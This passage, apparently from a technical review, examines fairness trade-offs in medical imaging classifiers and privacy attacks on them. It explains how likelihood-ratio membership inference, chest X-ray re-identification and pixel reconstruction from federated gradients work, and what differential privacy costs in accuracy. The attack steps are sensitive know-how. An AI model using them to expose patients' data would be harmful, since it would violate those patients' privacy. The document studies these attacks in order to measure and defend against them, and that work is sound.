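Zhang and colleagues took three methods that aim at equalised odds and raised the penalty weight λ step by step. They used the "no finding" label in MIMIC-CXR and groups defined by race and ethnicity. At large values of λ, the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates fell to zero, but the AUC dropped sharply and the scores became poor estimates of risk. No group did better on any measure of overall quality, and whenever the true-positive rate rose, specificity fell.

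Suppose a classifier misses 20% of disease in group A and 30% in group B, and a penalty brings both to 32%. The gap falls from 10 points to zero, but more sick patients in both groups go undiagnosed. Philosophers call this levelling down. If a paper reported only the gap, the result would look like a success.

Zong and colleagues argue that equal performance across groups matters most when patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds, because one group's advantage is then another's loss. In diagnosis, missing a tumour in one group doesn't help another, so they suggest judging a classifier by how well it performs for the worst-off group. Zhang and colleagues add a practical reason to prefer that aim. Anyone can take a classifier that performs as well as possible for the worst-off group and make it equal by worsening the results for other groups, but the reverse is much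 harder.

A fairness penalty can also equalise error rates measured against wrong labels, which retraining can't correct. Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist check 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that software had labelled "no finding", and only 64.1% of the labels were right. Label accuracy didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but each combination of the two had only about 200 reports, so the check could have missed a difference of several points. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, the age group in which the classifiers also performed worst.

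### Three experiments from 2026

Newer penalties target the errors at the operating threshold. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, search all age, race and sex groups at once. In each batch of 64 images, the software finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score. It then adds

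max(0, log Σ e^z over healthy patients + log Σ e^(−z) over sick patients in that group)

where z is the network's output before it becomes a score. The first sum is close to the highest output of any healthy patient, and the second is close to minus the lowest output of a sick patient in the group. The penalty therefore grows when those sick patients score below healthy ones. A mirror-image term deals with the group whose healthy patients score highest. With so few images per batch, chance must often decide which group counts as the worst.

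The table gives the average disparity over age, race and sex, and the change in AUC compared with ordinary training. The chest X-ray figures cover three findings in MIMIC-CXR, and the retinal figures cover glaucoma. "Train twice" means training the network again with more weight on the images it got wrong the first time.

| Method | Chest X-ray disparity | AUC change | Retinal disparity | AUC change |
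|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.254 | – | 0.354 | – |
| GroupDRO | 0.163 | −0.008 | 0.323 | −0.011 |
| Train twice | 0.156 | −0.015 | 0.273 | −0.061 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.154 | −0.010 | 0.290 | −0.008 |
| Worst-group penalty | 0.127 | −0.007 | 0.226 | −0.006 |

The penalty halved the disparity on chest X-rays with little loss of AUC. Older methods also reduced the disparity considerably, although they had barely reduced AUC gaps in the earlier trials. This fits the idea that much of the equalised-odds gap comes from shifted scores, which training can change without ranking patients more accurately.

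Kurian and colleagues calculate these disparities from ratios, not differences in percentage points. For both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate, they divide the lowest group rate by the highest, then average the two ratios and subtract the result from 1. If two groups have true-positive rates of 0.85 and 0.75 and false-positive rates of 0.10 and 0.06, the larger difference is 0.10, but their measure gives 0.26. They also kept only X-rays with at least one of the three findings, so every patient counted as healthy for one finding had at least one of the others. The results may not apply to a clinic where most X-rays are clear.

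Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, point out that a classifier can give different groups of patients equal scores for different reasons. The last layer of their network multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results, so each feature's contribution to the score can be measured. Suppose one feature raises the average output for sick women by 0.40 compared with all sick patients, and another lowers it by 0.35. The output differs by only 0.05, although the sizes of the two differences add up to 0.75. If a different camera removed the second feature, the first feature's difference of 0.40 would appear in the output.

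Their joint penalty covers both the difference in outputs and the total difference in contributions. They trained 960 models on skin images, grouped by sex, and retinal images, grouped by race. Adding the penalty on contributions to three existing output penalties reduced the equalised-odds gap on skin images from 5.5–6.0 points to 3.7–4.2, and on retinal images from 7.2–8.3 to 6.1–7.2. Balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points.

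But the researchers chose the settings and thresholds behind those figures after seeing the test results. They also chose from 25 combinations of settings for each joint method, compared with five for each output penalty alone. If the added penalty did nothing, and chance made the gap vary between settings with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 25 would look about 1.6 points fairer than the best of five. Their other main result, an improved range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, has the same weakness. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, although the cancellation of differences is a mathematical fact.

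In the third experiment, Wohlrapp and colleagues applied fairness methods to reconstruction software, which hospitals increasingly use to clean up images from low-dose X-rays or fast MRI scans before anyone reads them. The researchers added realistic noise to images, cleaned them with three kinds of reconstruction model and passed the results to a classifier that they did not retrain. On CheXpert, they tested 36 combinations of a finding and a reconstruction model. The equalised-odds gap by sex grew significantly in eight of these and shrank significantly in none. The gap by age grew in four and shrank in eight.

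They then retrained only the reconstruction models, either with rebalanced data or with an equalised-odds penalty.

| Median change in the gap, compared with original images | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | +24.1% | −1.9% | +3.3% |
| With rebalancing | +10.6% | 0.0% | +1.1% |
| With an equalised-odds penalty | +7.6% | −2.0% | +0.5% |

The penalty removed most of the extra gap by sex, but the average gap by sex was only 0.05, so 24% of it is about one percentage point. The much larger gap by age hardly changed. On brain MRI, the effects on the classifiers followed no consistent pattern. Wohlrapp and colleagues conclude that developers should work on the classifier first, since most of the gap arises there.

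### Fair at home, unfair elsewhere

The largest external test of fairness is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which Yuzhe Yang and four co-authors published in 2024. They used six chest X-ray collections from Boston, Stanford, Bethesda (two), Alicante and Hanoi, along with 32,259 skin images and 6,800 retinal photographs. On MIMIC-CXR alone they trained 3,456 models, one for each combination of four findings, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts.

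The gaps were differences in how often the models missed disease. On chest X-rays, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. For diabetic eye disease, the gap was 43 points between people aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, but 3 points between men and women. On skin images, the gaps were below 2 points.

Using a frozen-feature test like that of Glocker and colleagues, the team found that models that encoded more about a patient's group also tended to have larger gaps:

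| Finding and grouping | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|
| No finding, age | 0.82 |
| No finding, sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart, age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion, race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax, sex | 0.59 |

The researchers interpret this as evidence that models use demographics as a shortcut, a pattern that helps on the training data but has no medical basis. The correlation doesn't prove this, because age is related to many diseases. A model that has learned more about disease will therefore also reveal more about age, and its scores may differ more between age groups at one threshold.

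On patients from the training hospital, a model trained in the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. GroupDRO and adversarial removal closed this gap at a similar AUC. For "no finding", however, models with smaller gaps had lower F1 scores and larger differences between groups in how well their scores matched actual risk. For age, the correlation between the gaps and these differences was −0.85. This is the conflict between equalised odds and calibration that Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

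The team then tested the Boston models on the other five collections combined. Models with a better AUC in Boston also had a better AUC elsewhere, for every finding and grouping. Fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. The correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for pleural effusion with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax with patients grouped by sex and race combined, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere in the second case. Of the 16 combinations of finding and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

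A model trained at Stanford shows how a gap can open. It had almost no difference between men and women in wrong "no finding" calls at Stanford, but a difference of 3.2 points in Boston. The error rate had risen by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women. In general,

gap elsewhere = gap at home + change in group B's rate − change in group A's rate

so a gap of zero at home gives no protection if the move affects one group more than the other.

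Developers often have data from only one hospital, so Yuzhe Yang's team also studied which model they should choose. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, finding and grouping, the models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller average gaps on the external data than the models with the smallest gap on the original hospital's data. Adversarial removal did best among the training methods. The reported P values, one of them 10⁻⁹³, appear to have the same fault as those in the CheXzero audit, because this test can't give a value below about 10⁻²⁴ when it compares 42 results with another 42. The 42 combinations also share the same few hospitals, and CheXpert is the only external dataset that records race.

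Other work supports parts of this account. When Zong and colleagues tested models on external data, some methods that had ranked above ordinary training on the original data ranked below it. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering images at random during training improves fairness and makes patients' demographics harder to detect. Yang and colleagues found that CheXzero, which had larger gaps than radiologists, also encoded far more about race than radiologists could recognise, though a single model can't establish that the two are linked.

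Measurements of encoding are more open to dispute, as Glocker and colleagues showed with a network that had never seen an X-ray. Several automated detectors in *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts, detected demographic encoding every time they were run on data that contained none. Yuzhe Yang's team compared models with each other and did not use those detectors. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than a yes-or-no verdict on whether a single model encodes demographic information.

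### Whether a classifier should ignore demographics

Petersen and colleagues argue that removing demographic encoding is not an obvious remedy for unfairness, even if the two are associated. Their argument depends on what "removing" means.

In the strictest sense, nobody can tell a patient's group from the features. The classifier must then flag the same share of patients in every group, even if the disease is more common in one. If it flags a share q of each group and the prevalences are p₁ and p₂, the error rates are at least |q − p₁| and |q − p₂|, which add up to at least |p₁ − p₂|. With prevalences of 10% and 30%, the two groups' error rates must total at least 20 percentage points, however good the images are.

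A weaker version requires only that the features look alike across groups among patients with the same diagnosis. This implies equalised odds, but it can require treating similar patients differently. Suppose sick patients in group A usually have advanced disease and those in group B mild disease. To match the two groups' features, the network has to represent a mild case in group B like an advanced case in group A. Two patients with the same mild disease could then get different scores because of their group. The requirement also prevents the network from giving less certain scores where the image is harder to read, for example because breast tissue covers part of the lungs.

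Another possible requirement is that the score stay the same if only the patient's sex changed. Sex affects body shape, organ size and the form a disease takes, so someone would have to decide which of these to change in the imaginary image. Petersen and colleagues consider this impractical in many cases. They add that encoding can be useful, because a network might learn the relevant physical differences on a continuous scale, which could suit people of mixed ancestry or nonbinary people better than fixed categories do. Tian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DuetMoE*, go further by using the group label to choose which parts of a network process an image, mostly for outlining organs and tumours.

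The argument for removing group information is that it should help a classifier work at other hospitals. A link between group and disease may exist only at the training hospital, perhaps because of whom its doctors refer for X-rays. A network that relies on the link will make more mistakes where it doesn't hold, and removing the group information prevents that reliance. The external results for adversarial removal support this argument. Petersen and colleagues accept that removal can help when developers have no labelled images from the new hospital, and that discouraging a network from encoding the group more strongly than necessary may be better than forbidding the encoding altogether. They doubt that removal generally makes models work better on new groups, and cite benchmarks from outside medicine that suggest it doesn't.

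The disagreement is therefore partly about which links between group and disease are stable. Discarding age loses useful information if younger patients are healthier at both hospitals, but it may prevent errors at the second hospital if they are healthier only at the first. Researchers can't tell which is true from the training hospital's images alone. Askari and Golnari's later experiment on erasing demographic information measured privacy as well as fairness.

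### What one hospital's result says about another

A fairness result may not hold at a different threshold, even with the same patients. Suppose group A's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick ones. In group B, the standard deviation is 1.5 and the centres are −0.5 and 2.5. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups.

| | True-positive rate, A | True-positive rate, B | False-positive rate, A | False-positive rate, B |
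|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1 | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| Threshold 2 | 50% | 63% | 2% | 5% |

At a threshold of 1, the classifier satisfies equalised odds exactly. If a hospital raised the threshold to 2 to reduce false alarms, sensitivity would be 13 percentage points lower in group A than in group B. A vendor's statement that the classifier is fair would be true only at the first threshold.

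At another hospital, not only the threshold but also the scanners, referral habits, mix of ages and labels may differ, and each difference can affect one group more than another. Petersen and colleagues point out that whether error rates are equal across groups depends on the dataset as well as the model.

Results from one hospital can help another decide which classifiers to try. A large gap at the first hospital is a reason to look for the same gap at the second, and a good AUC at the first is a fair sign of a good AUC at the second. But a small gap at one hospital is not enough to conclude that the gap will be small at another. Even the correlation of 0.98 for pleural effusion means only that the order of the models was nearly the same in both places, and all of them could have had larger gaps after the move. A hospital has to measure its own gap by comparing error rates among its own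 patients at the threshold it will use, with enough sick patients in each group to tell a real difference from chance.

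## Privacy audits and training with differential privacy

To test whether a medical image classifier reveals whose images it was trained on, researchers attack classifiers whose training data they know and count how often the attack is right. A hospital can't learn this from the classifier's error rates on its own patients. Most of these audits use membership inference, and until recently most reported its success only as an average over all records.

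### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

The simplest attack labels an image as training data if the classifier is very confident about it. But a classifier may also be 99% confident about an easy image that was never in its training data, such as a textbook case of pneumonia. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this attack on a network that classifies everyday photographs. The attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images about which the network was most confident.

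Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack, takes the difficulty of each image into account. The attacker trains many reference models, half of them with the target image and half without it. From each one the attacker takes the confidence p in the image's correct label and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)), because these values roughly follow a bell curve. That gives one curve for models trained with the image and another for models trained without it. The attacker then sends the image to the target classifier, converts its confidence in the same way and computes

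likelihood ratio = height of the "with" curve at that value / height of the "without" curve at that value

If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the image was in the training set. Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with the "with" curve centred on 4 (a confidence of 98%) and the "without" curve on 2 (88%). A target classifier that is 97% confident gives a value of 3.48 and a ratio of 2.6, which is mild evidence of membership. For an easy image, both curves might be centred near 4, and the same confidence would be no evidence either way.

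The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that, if the curves are accurate, no other test of the same measurement finds more members at a given false-positive rate than the likelihood-ratio attack. On the everyday photographs, this attack found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the simple attack found almost none. Their average accuracies were much closer, at 63.8% and 59.4%. A version that needs less computation uses only reference models trained without the image and checks whether the target classifier is unusually confident compared with them.

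### What the attacker needs and what membership reveals

In *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, the computer scientist Georg Kaissis says an attacker needs access to the model, the patient's record (perhaps from a cyberattack), and computers running models trained on the same type of data.

An attacker who already has a patient's X-ray, as the second requirement assumes, can look for disease in it directly. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, therefore call this kind of attack "arguably of very low practical relevance". Kaissis and Daniel Rueckert, who co-wrote that paper, later took part in the audit by Knolle and colleagues, who treat membership inference as a serious risk.

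Whether revealing that a patient's record was in the training set harms their privacy depends on what the record leaves out. Moritz Knolle, the audit's first author, and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The blood test alone doesn't show that someone has cancer, but membership in the training set does. Knolle imagines a former cancer patient whose insurer learns of this and charges a higher premium.

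Several public image collections come from a hospital's general patients. Learning that someone is in CheXpert, for example, reveals mainly that they had a chest X-ray at Stanford. An audit on such data measures how well a membership inference attack works, but the attack would be harmful only against a model trained on a narrower group.

How far an attacker can trust a positive answer also depends on how many of the people tested were members of the training set. With a true-positive rate of 8.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 99% of "member" answers are right if half the people tested were members, but only 46% are right if 1% were. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that most earlier tests assumed an even split, which favours the attacker. They also found the attack much weaker against networks trained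 with good precautions against overfitting, and weaker still when training started from a pretrained network. Their data were photographs, traffic signs and shopping records, so the size of the effect may differ for medical images.

### An audit of individual patients

Knolle and colleagues audited seven datasets, five of which contain images (CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, EMBED, FairVision and Fitzpatrick 17k). The other two contain electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 small networks, each on a random half of the patients, and took standard precautions against overfitting. On the image datasets, the networks had diagnostic AUCs of 0.82 to 0.94.

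Each record was therefore in the training data of about 100 networks and missing from the data of the other 100. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the converted confidences in each set, the attack's AUC for that record is

θ = Φ[ (m_with − m_without) / √(s_with² + s_without²) ]

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With curves centred on 4 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, θ is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. With curves centred on 4.1 and 4.0, it is 0.53. A patient's score is the highest θ among their records.

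The team had to keep each patient's records together when drawing the random halves. In early trials they drew records individually, so networks trained without a given image had often trained on a similar image of the same patient. This made the attack look less successful than it was.

Across all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But every dataset had a small group of highly exposed patients, and for some of them the attack was almost always right. Chance can't explain such scores, because with 100 networks on each side, the θ of a record that leaks nothing would typically be off by about 0.04, and even the highest of 20 such values would rarely exceed 0.65.

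The number of highly exposed patients rose steeply with larger networks. On the skin photographs of Fitzpatrick 17k, where each photograph counts as one patient, the results were:

| Network | Image size in pixels | Patients with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 by 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 by 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 by 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
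| Vision transformer | 128 by 128 | 1 in 10 |

Of about 16,500 photographs, these shares amount to none, one or two, about 17 and about 1,650. Knolle and colleagues attribute the rise to network size and link it to Feldman's proof that an accurate model may have to memorise rare cases. But the biggest increase came when the same transformer was given larger images, so image resolution may matter as much as network size. Almost all of the audit used images of 64 by 64 pixels, far smaller than hospital images, so it may underestimate the privacy risk that clinical models pose to patients.

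The comparison could also exaggerate the effect of size, because the team saved computing time by giving the larger networks the training settings that had worked best for the small one. The larger networks may have overfitted as a result. The transformer trained on the larger images had already been pretrained on more than 14 million everyday photographs, so pretraining did not reliably protect privacy here, unlike in Jebreel and Sánchez's tests.

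Larger networks were much more accurate on the skin photographs but exposed more patients, so developers would have to choose between accuracy and privacy. On CheXpert, larger networks also exposed more patients, but the transformers were less accurate than the convolutional networks. A developer who chose a transformer for chest X-rays would therefore have exposed more patients with no diagnostic benefit.

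### Groups among the most exposed records

Knolle and colleagues then took the 1% of records with the highest θ and compared each group's share of those records with its share of the whole dataset. The last column of the table is calculated from the one before it. If exposure were unrelated to group, every figure in the last column would be 1%.

| Dataset | Group | Share of the most exposed records, compared with the whole dataset | Part of the group among the most exposed |
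|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED | Finding suspicious of cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |
| EMBED | Extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |
| EMBED | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% | 1.9% |
| EMBED | Benign finding | +60% | 1.6% |
| Emergency records | Medicaid patients | +126% | 2.3% |
| Emergency records | Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
| Emergency records | Cancer patients | +18% | 1.2% |

The EMBED networks were trained to predict breast density without any information about tumours, yet mammograms with a suspicious finding were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the dataset as a whole. On each of the two chest X-ray collections, two of the three comparisons that the team could test were statistically significant.

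Most of the strongly over-represented groups supplied less than a fifth of their dataset's records. This fits the theory that networks memorise unusual cases, but group size correlated only weakly to moderately with exposure, so it is only a partial explanation. The team also warns that the racial differences in EMBED probably reflect differences in breast density.

The top 1% is defined by rank, so it shows who is most exposed in a dataset but not how exposed they are. The significance tests treat images as independent, although the women in the EMBED analysis had an average of 18.5 mammograms each. One unusual patient can therefore have many images in the top 1%, and the very small P values overstate the certainty.

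### An attack on two public models

To try a more realistic attack, Knolle and colleagues attacked two chest X-ray classifiers from an open-source library, one trained on CheXpert and one on MIMIC-CXR. They used a newer likelihood-ratio attack that needs only one or two reference models. Their reference model was a ready-made PadChest model from the same library, so the attacker didn't need to train a model or have special hardware.

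The test used 25,000 X-rays from each collection. CheXpert images counted as members for the CheXpert model and as non-members for the MIMIC-CXR model, and MIMIC-CXR images the other way round. The attack's AUC was 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model. If its scores for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, the attack would find only about 3% of members for the CheXpert model and 4% for the MIMIC-CXR model at a false-positive rate of 1%.

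Part of this success may come from differences between the hospitals rather than from information about individual patients. A classifier trained on Stanford X-rays is probably more confident about any Stanford X-ray than about one from Boston, even if the patient was not in the training set. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this difference and argue that a real attacker would benefit from it too. But to show that the models reveal whether an individual patient was in the training set, the non-members would have to come from the same hospital as the members.

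### Why the patient scores may be too high

The 200-model audit avoids that problem because members and non-members come from the same dataset. But it has another, which *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes. Two random halves of one dataset share about half their patients, so networks trained on them differ less than networks trained on entirely new patients would. This makes the "with" and "without" curves too narrow, so they overlap less and θ rises.

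If a network trains on N of the available N₊ records, and all the variation comes from the choice of records, the corrected value is

θ_corrected = Φ[ √(1 − N/N₊) × Φ⁻¹(θ) ]

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. With half the records, a θ of 0.95 falls to 0.88 and a θ of 0.99 falls to 0.95. A patient would thus need an uncorrected score of about 0.99 to stay above the line that Knolle and colleagues use for near-perfect success.

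Some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which sharing patients doesn't reduce, so this correction can go too far. Jälkö and colleagues found that it went too far on census records, but on lymph node tiles it brought the average close to the value from a much larger pool of data. They did not recalculate the medical audit. The correction would probably reduce the number of patients above 0.95, but it can't lower a score of 0.99 to chance level.

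The exposed patients may also change from one training run to the next. Jebreel and Sánchez found that the records an attack singled out at very low false-positive rates differed greatly between runs, while rankings of all records were more stable. A developer therefore can't rely on running one attack and deleting the few records it identifies.

### Recognising a patient from another X-ray

Membership inference requires the attacker to have at least part of the actual training record. In the audit by Knolle and colleagues, some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only 20 of the 64 items in an emergency record, or one of the 12 leads of an electrocardiogram. Re-identification works with a different image of the same person and needs no diagnostic classifier. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network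 on NIH ChestX-ray14 to tell whether two X-rays show the same person. The network processes both images in the same way and compares the results.

The network had an AUC of 0.994. One version recognised 97% of pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken 12 years apart. In a second test, the researchers used one X-ray to search for others of the same patient. The closest match showed the right patient in 99.6% of searches, and in 94.4% when they tested the network on CheXpert without retraining it.

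An attacker with a named person's X-ray could use this method to find that person in a supposedly anonymous collection and read the diagnoses and ages recorded there. This is harder than it looks from these figures. The best version of the pairwise test wrongly matched 1.8% of X-rays from different people, so comparing one X-ray with all 112,120 in the collection would give about 2,000 false matches. Searching for the closest image avoids most of these, but it always returns an image, even when the person isn't in the collection.

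Radiologists are much worse than software at recognising patients from their chest X-rays. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), 33 readers each viewed 12 chest X-rays at least a day after a first session. Half of the X-rays showed patients from that session. The readers recognised half of these returning patients, but also claimed to remember 20% of the new ones. They correctly recalled a patient's pseudonym or place in the sequence in only five of 396 cases. A dataset therefore cannot be shown to be anonymous by checking whether staff would recognise the patients in it.

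When the training images are public, an attacker can search them directly and has little need for membership inference. The attack matters more for models whose training data stay inside a hospital.

### Images rebuilt from training updates

Federated learning is meant to let several hospitals train one network together while each keeps its data in the hospital. Each hospital computes gradients on its own images and sends only the gradients to a central server, which combines them and sends back an updated network. The hospitals do not publish a dataset that an outsider could search.

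But the gradients can contain the images. Ziller and colleagues tested an attacker who runs the server and can choose the network's design. The attacker puts a simple layer at the front, where each unit computes

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

from the pixels x. By the chain rule, the gradient for weight wᵢ is the gradient for h multiplied by xᵢ, and the gradient for b is just the gradient for h. Dividing one by the other gives the pixel:

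xᵢ = (gradient for wᵢ) / (gradient for b)

If the gradient for b is 0.02 and the gradient for a weight is 0.012, the pixel's value is 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.6. When the server also had hospitals send the gradient for one image at a time, the attack recovered nearly every image from ordinary training. With a normal batch of 3,328 images, whose gradients are combined, it recovered fewer than 5%. Ziller and colleagues note that any hospital inspecting the network would notice the extra layer.

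The three attacks differ in what the attacker must already have:

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | All or part of the patient's record, and the finished model's answers | Whether the record was in the training set |
| Re-identification | Any comparable image of the patient and a published dataset | The patient's other images and details |
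| Reconstruction from updates | Control of the server during joint training | The image itself |

Federated learning doesn't protect the finished model against membership inference. The model's parameters still depend on every hospital's images, and an attacker needs only the model's outputs, not the updates used to train it. *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021) demonstrated the attack on networks that estimate age from brain scans, after both central and federated training.

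### How differentially private training works

Differential privacy limits all of these attacks on a model or its updates, though not the search of a published dataset. Developers obtain it by clipping each image's gradient and adding noise. For a batch of B images with gradients gᵢ, the software calculates

update = (1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C / |gᵢ|) + noise ]

Multiplying each image's gradient gᵢ by min(1, C / |gᵢ|) clips it, so no image can change the sum of gradients by more than C. Random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C can then hide whether any one image was in the training data. The method adds this noise to the updates and leaves the images unchanged, although TUM's press release describes it as making small modifications to the training data.

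Each step reveals a little, and a program called an accountant adds up the loss over the whole training run. In the rule that Ziller and colleagues use, the loss from one step is proportional to q² / σ², where q is the share of the training set in each batch. Going through the data E times takes E / q steps, so the total is proportional to

E × q / σ²

Small datasets therefore need more noise for the same privacy budget. The team trained on HAM10000, which has about 10,000 skin images, for 100 passes with batches of 2,048. On RadImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, they used 50 passes and batches of 3,328. By this rule, the skin classifier needs more than ten times as much noise as the RadImageNet classifier for the same budget.

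### The cost in accuracy

Ziller and colleagues measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The worst-case figures are theoretical upper limits on how many images an attacker could reconstruct, even if the attacker already has the image in question and unlimited computing power.

| Privacy budget ε | RadImageNet, accuracy | RadImageNet, worst case | HAM10000, accuracy | HAM10000, worst case |
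|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.00% | 0.156 | 0.03% |
| 8 | 0.688 | 0.04% | 0.375 | 1.22% |
| 32 (RadImageNet) or 20 (HAM10000) | 0.700 | 13.18% | 0.428 | 22.30% |
| 10¹² (RadImageNet) or 10⁹ (HAM10000) | 0.708 | 100% | 0.520 | 100% |
| No differential privacy | 0.718 | 100% | 0.517 | 100% |

At a privacy budget of 1, the RadImageNet classifier kept 90% of its score, but the skin classifier was only a little better than guessing. For networks trained on 131 liver CT scans to outline organs and tumours, the overlap between the predicted and true tumour areas fell from 28% to 3%, even at a looser budget of 8.

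These losses may be larger than necessary because the team used small networks, trained them all from random parameters and chose most settings only at a privacy budget of 8. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic, citing several studies, including this one, as evidence that strong privacy need not reduce accuracy much. The RadImageNet results give that view some support, but the skin and liver results contradict it for datasets of the size many hospitals have.

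Ziller and colleagues suggest using a very large privacy budget as a compromise between privacy and accuracy. At a budget of 10⁹ for the skin and liver images and 10¹² for RadImageNet, their attack through the server failed on every image, and accuracy was almost the same as in ordinary training. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

Even a little noise helps against that attack, because it disrupts the exact division of one gradient by another. But a privacy budget of a billion gives no guarantee, since the worst-case limit on reconstruction is 100%, and the claim of safety rests on tests with only one kind of attack. At a budget of 10¹⁵, the same attack again recovered 39% of the liver images, and the team warns that future attacks could do better. The team did not measure membership inference at these budgets, so a hospital that adopted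 one could not tell patients that their participation was secret.

Knolle and colleagues did measure it on EMBED and the electrocardiograms, and found that patients' scores fell as the privacy budget shrank. They also recommend strict control over who can use a model, which does not reduce accuracy but fails if the attacker is an authorised user. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle notes that hospitals have not widely adopted differential privacy.

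### Protecting an image and protecting a patient

A differential privacy guarantee for single records is weaker for a patient who has several. In Knolle and colleagues' experiments, at a privacy budget of 1, some patients had scores above the limit that the guarantee implies for one record.

Privacy budgets roughly add up across a patient's images. For a woman with 18.5 mammograms, the average in EMBED, a budget of 1 per image becomes about 18.5 in total, which rules out practically no attack. The remedy is to treat all of a patient's images as one unit, clipping their combined gradient and counting patients instead of images when calculating the budget.

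The EMBED analysis had 360,159 mammograms but only 19,429 women, so a batch of women makes up a share of the dataset about 18.5 times as large as a batch of the same number of mammograms. Under the E × q / σ² rule, protecting each woman rather than each mammogram therefore takes about four times as much noise for the same privacy budget.

Developers can set a privacy budget per patient only if they know which images belong to which patient. Ziller and colleagues lacked this information for RadImageNet, where some patients contributed several images, so their privacy budgets for that dataset apply to individual images. A patient with ten images in the dataset may therefore have far weaker protection than the budget in the table indicates.

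## Studies that measure more than one property

A hospital needs a single classifier that is robust, fair and private, but researchers usually test each property on a different model. The few studies that measure two properties together mostly measure fairness and privacy. Fewer measure fairness and robustness, and hardly any measure privacy and robustness together on medical images.

### Private training and patient groups

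Differentially private training clips the large gradients produced by images that are hard to classify, so it could reduce accuracy most in patient groups with many such images. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues tested this in *Private, fair and accurate* (2024), using 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients of a hospital in Aachen. Radiologists had labelled every image for eight findings. The team first trained the network on public MIMIC-CXR images without differential privacy, then on the Aachen images with it.

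| Privacy budget ε | AUC, average of eight findings |
|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.897 |
| 7.89 | 0.874 |
| 0.29 | 0.831 |

The team describes 0.874 as 97% of the ordinary AUC, but random guessing already gives 0.5. The network kept 94% of its advantage over guessing at a privacy budget of 7.89 and 83% at 0.29. These budgets apply to single images. Patients had 4.3 images on average, so for an average patient 0.29 becomes about 1.2 and 7.89 becomes about 34, which guarantees almost no privacy.

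Private training left most differences between groups unchanged. The network was slightly less accurate for patients over 70 with or without private training, and a tighter privacy budget didn't change that. It was most accurate for patients under 30, even though they were the smallest group, and their advantage grew as the budget shrank. Tayebi Arasteh's team suggests that young people's X-rays are easier to read, partly because young people cooperate better during imaging. If so, the result fits the clipping argument, in which the difficulty of a group's images matters more than its size.

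The team looked for the same pattern across the eight findings. The loss of AUC had a correlation of 0.44 with how hard a finding was to recognise and 0.06 with how many examples it had. With only eight findings, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so neither is significant and the comparison adds little evidence.

The fairness measure is a bigger limitation. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues call it "statistical parity difference", but they define it as the difference in accuracy between groups, which can be zero when error rates differ. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups are sick. If a classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 in one group, and rates of 0.80 and 0.10 in the other, its accuracy is 85% in both, but the equalised-odds gap is 0.10. The Aachen results therefore don't show whether private training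 changed the balance between missed disease and false alarms.

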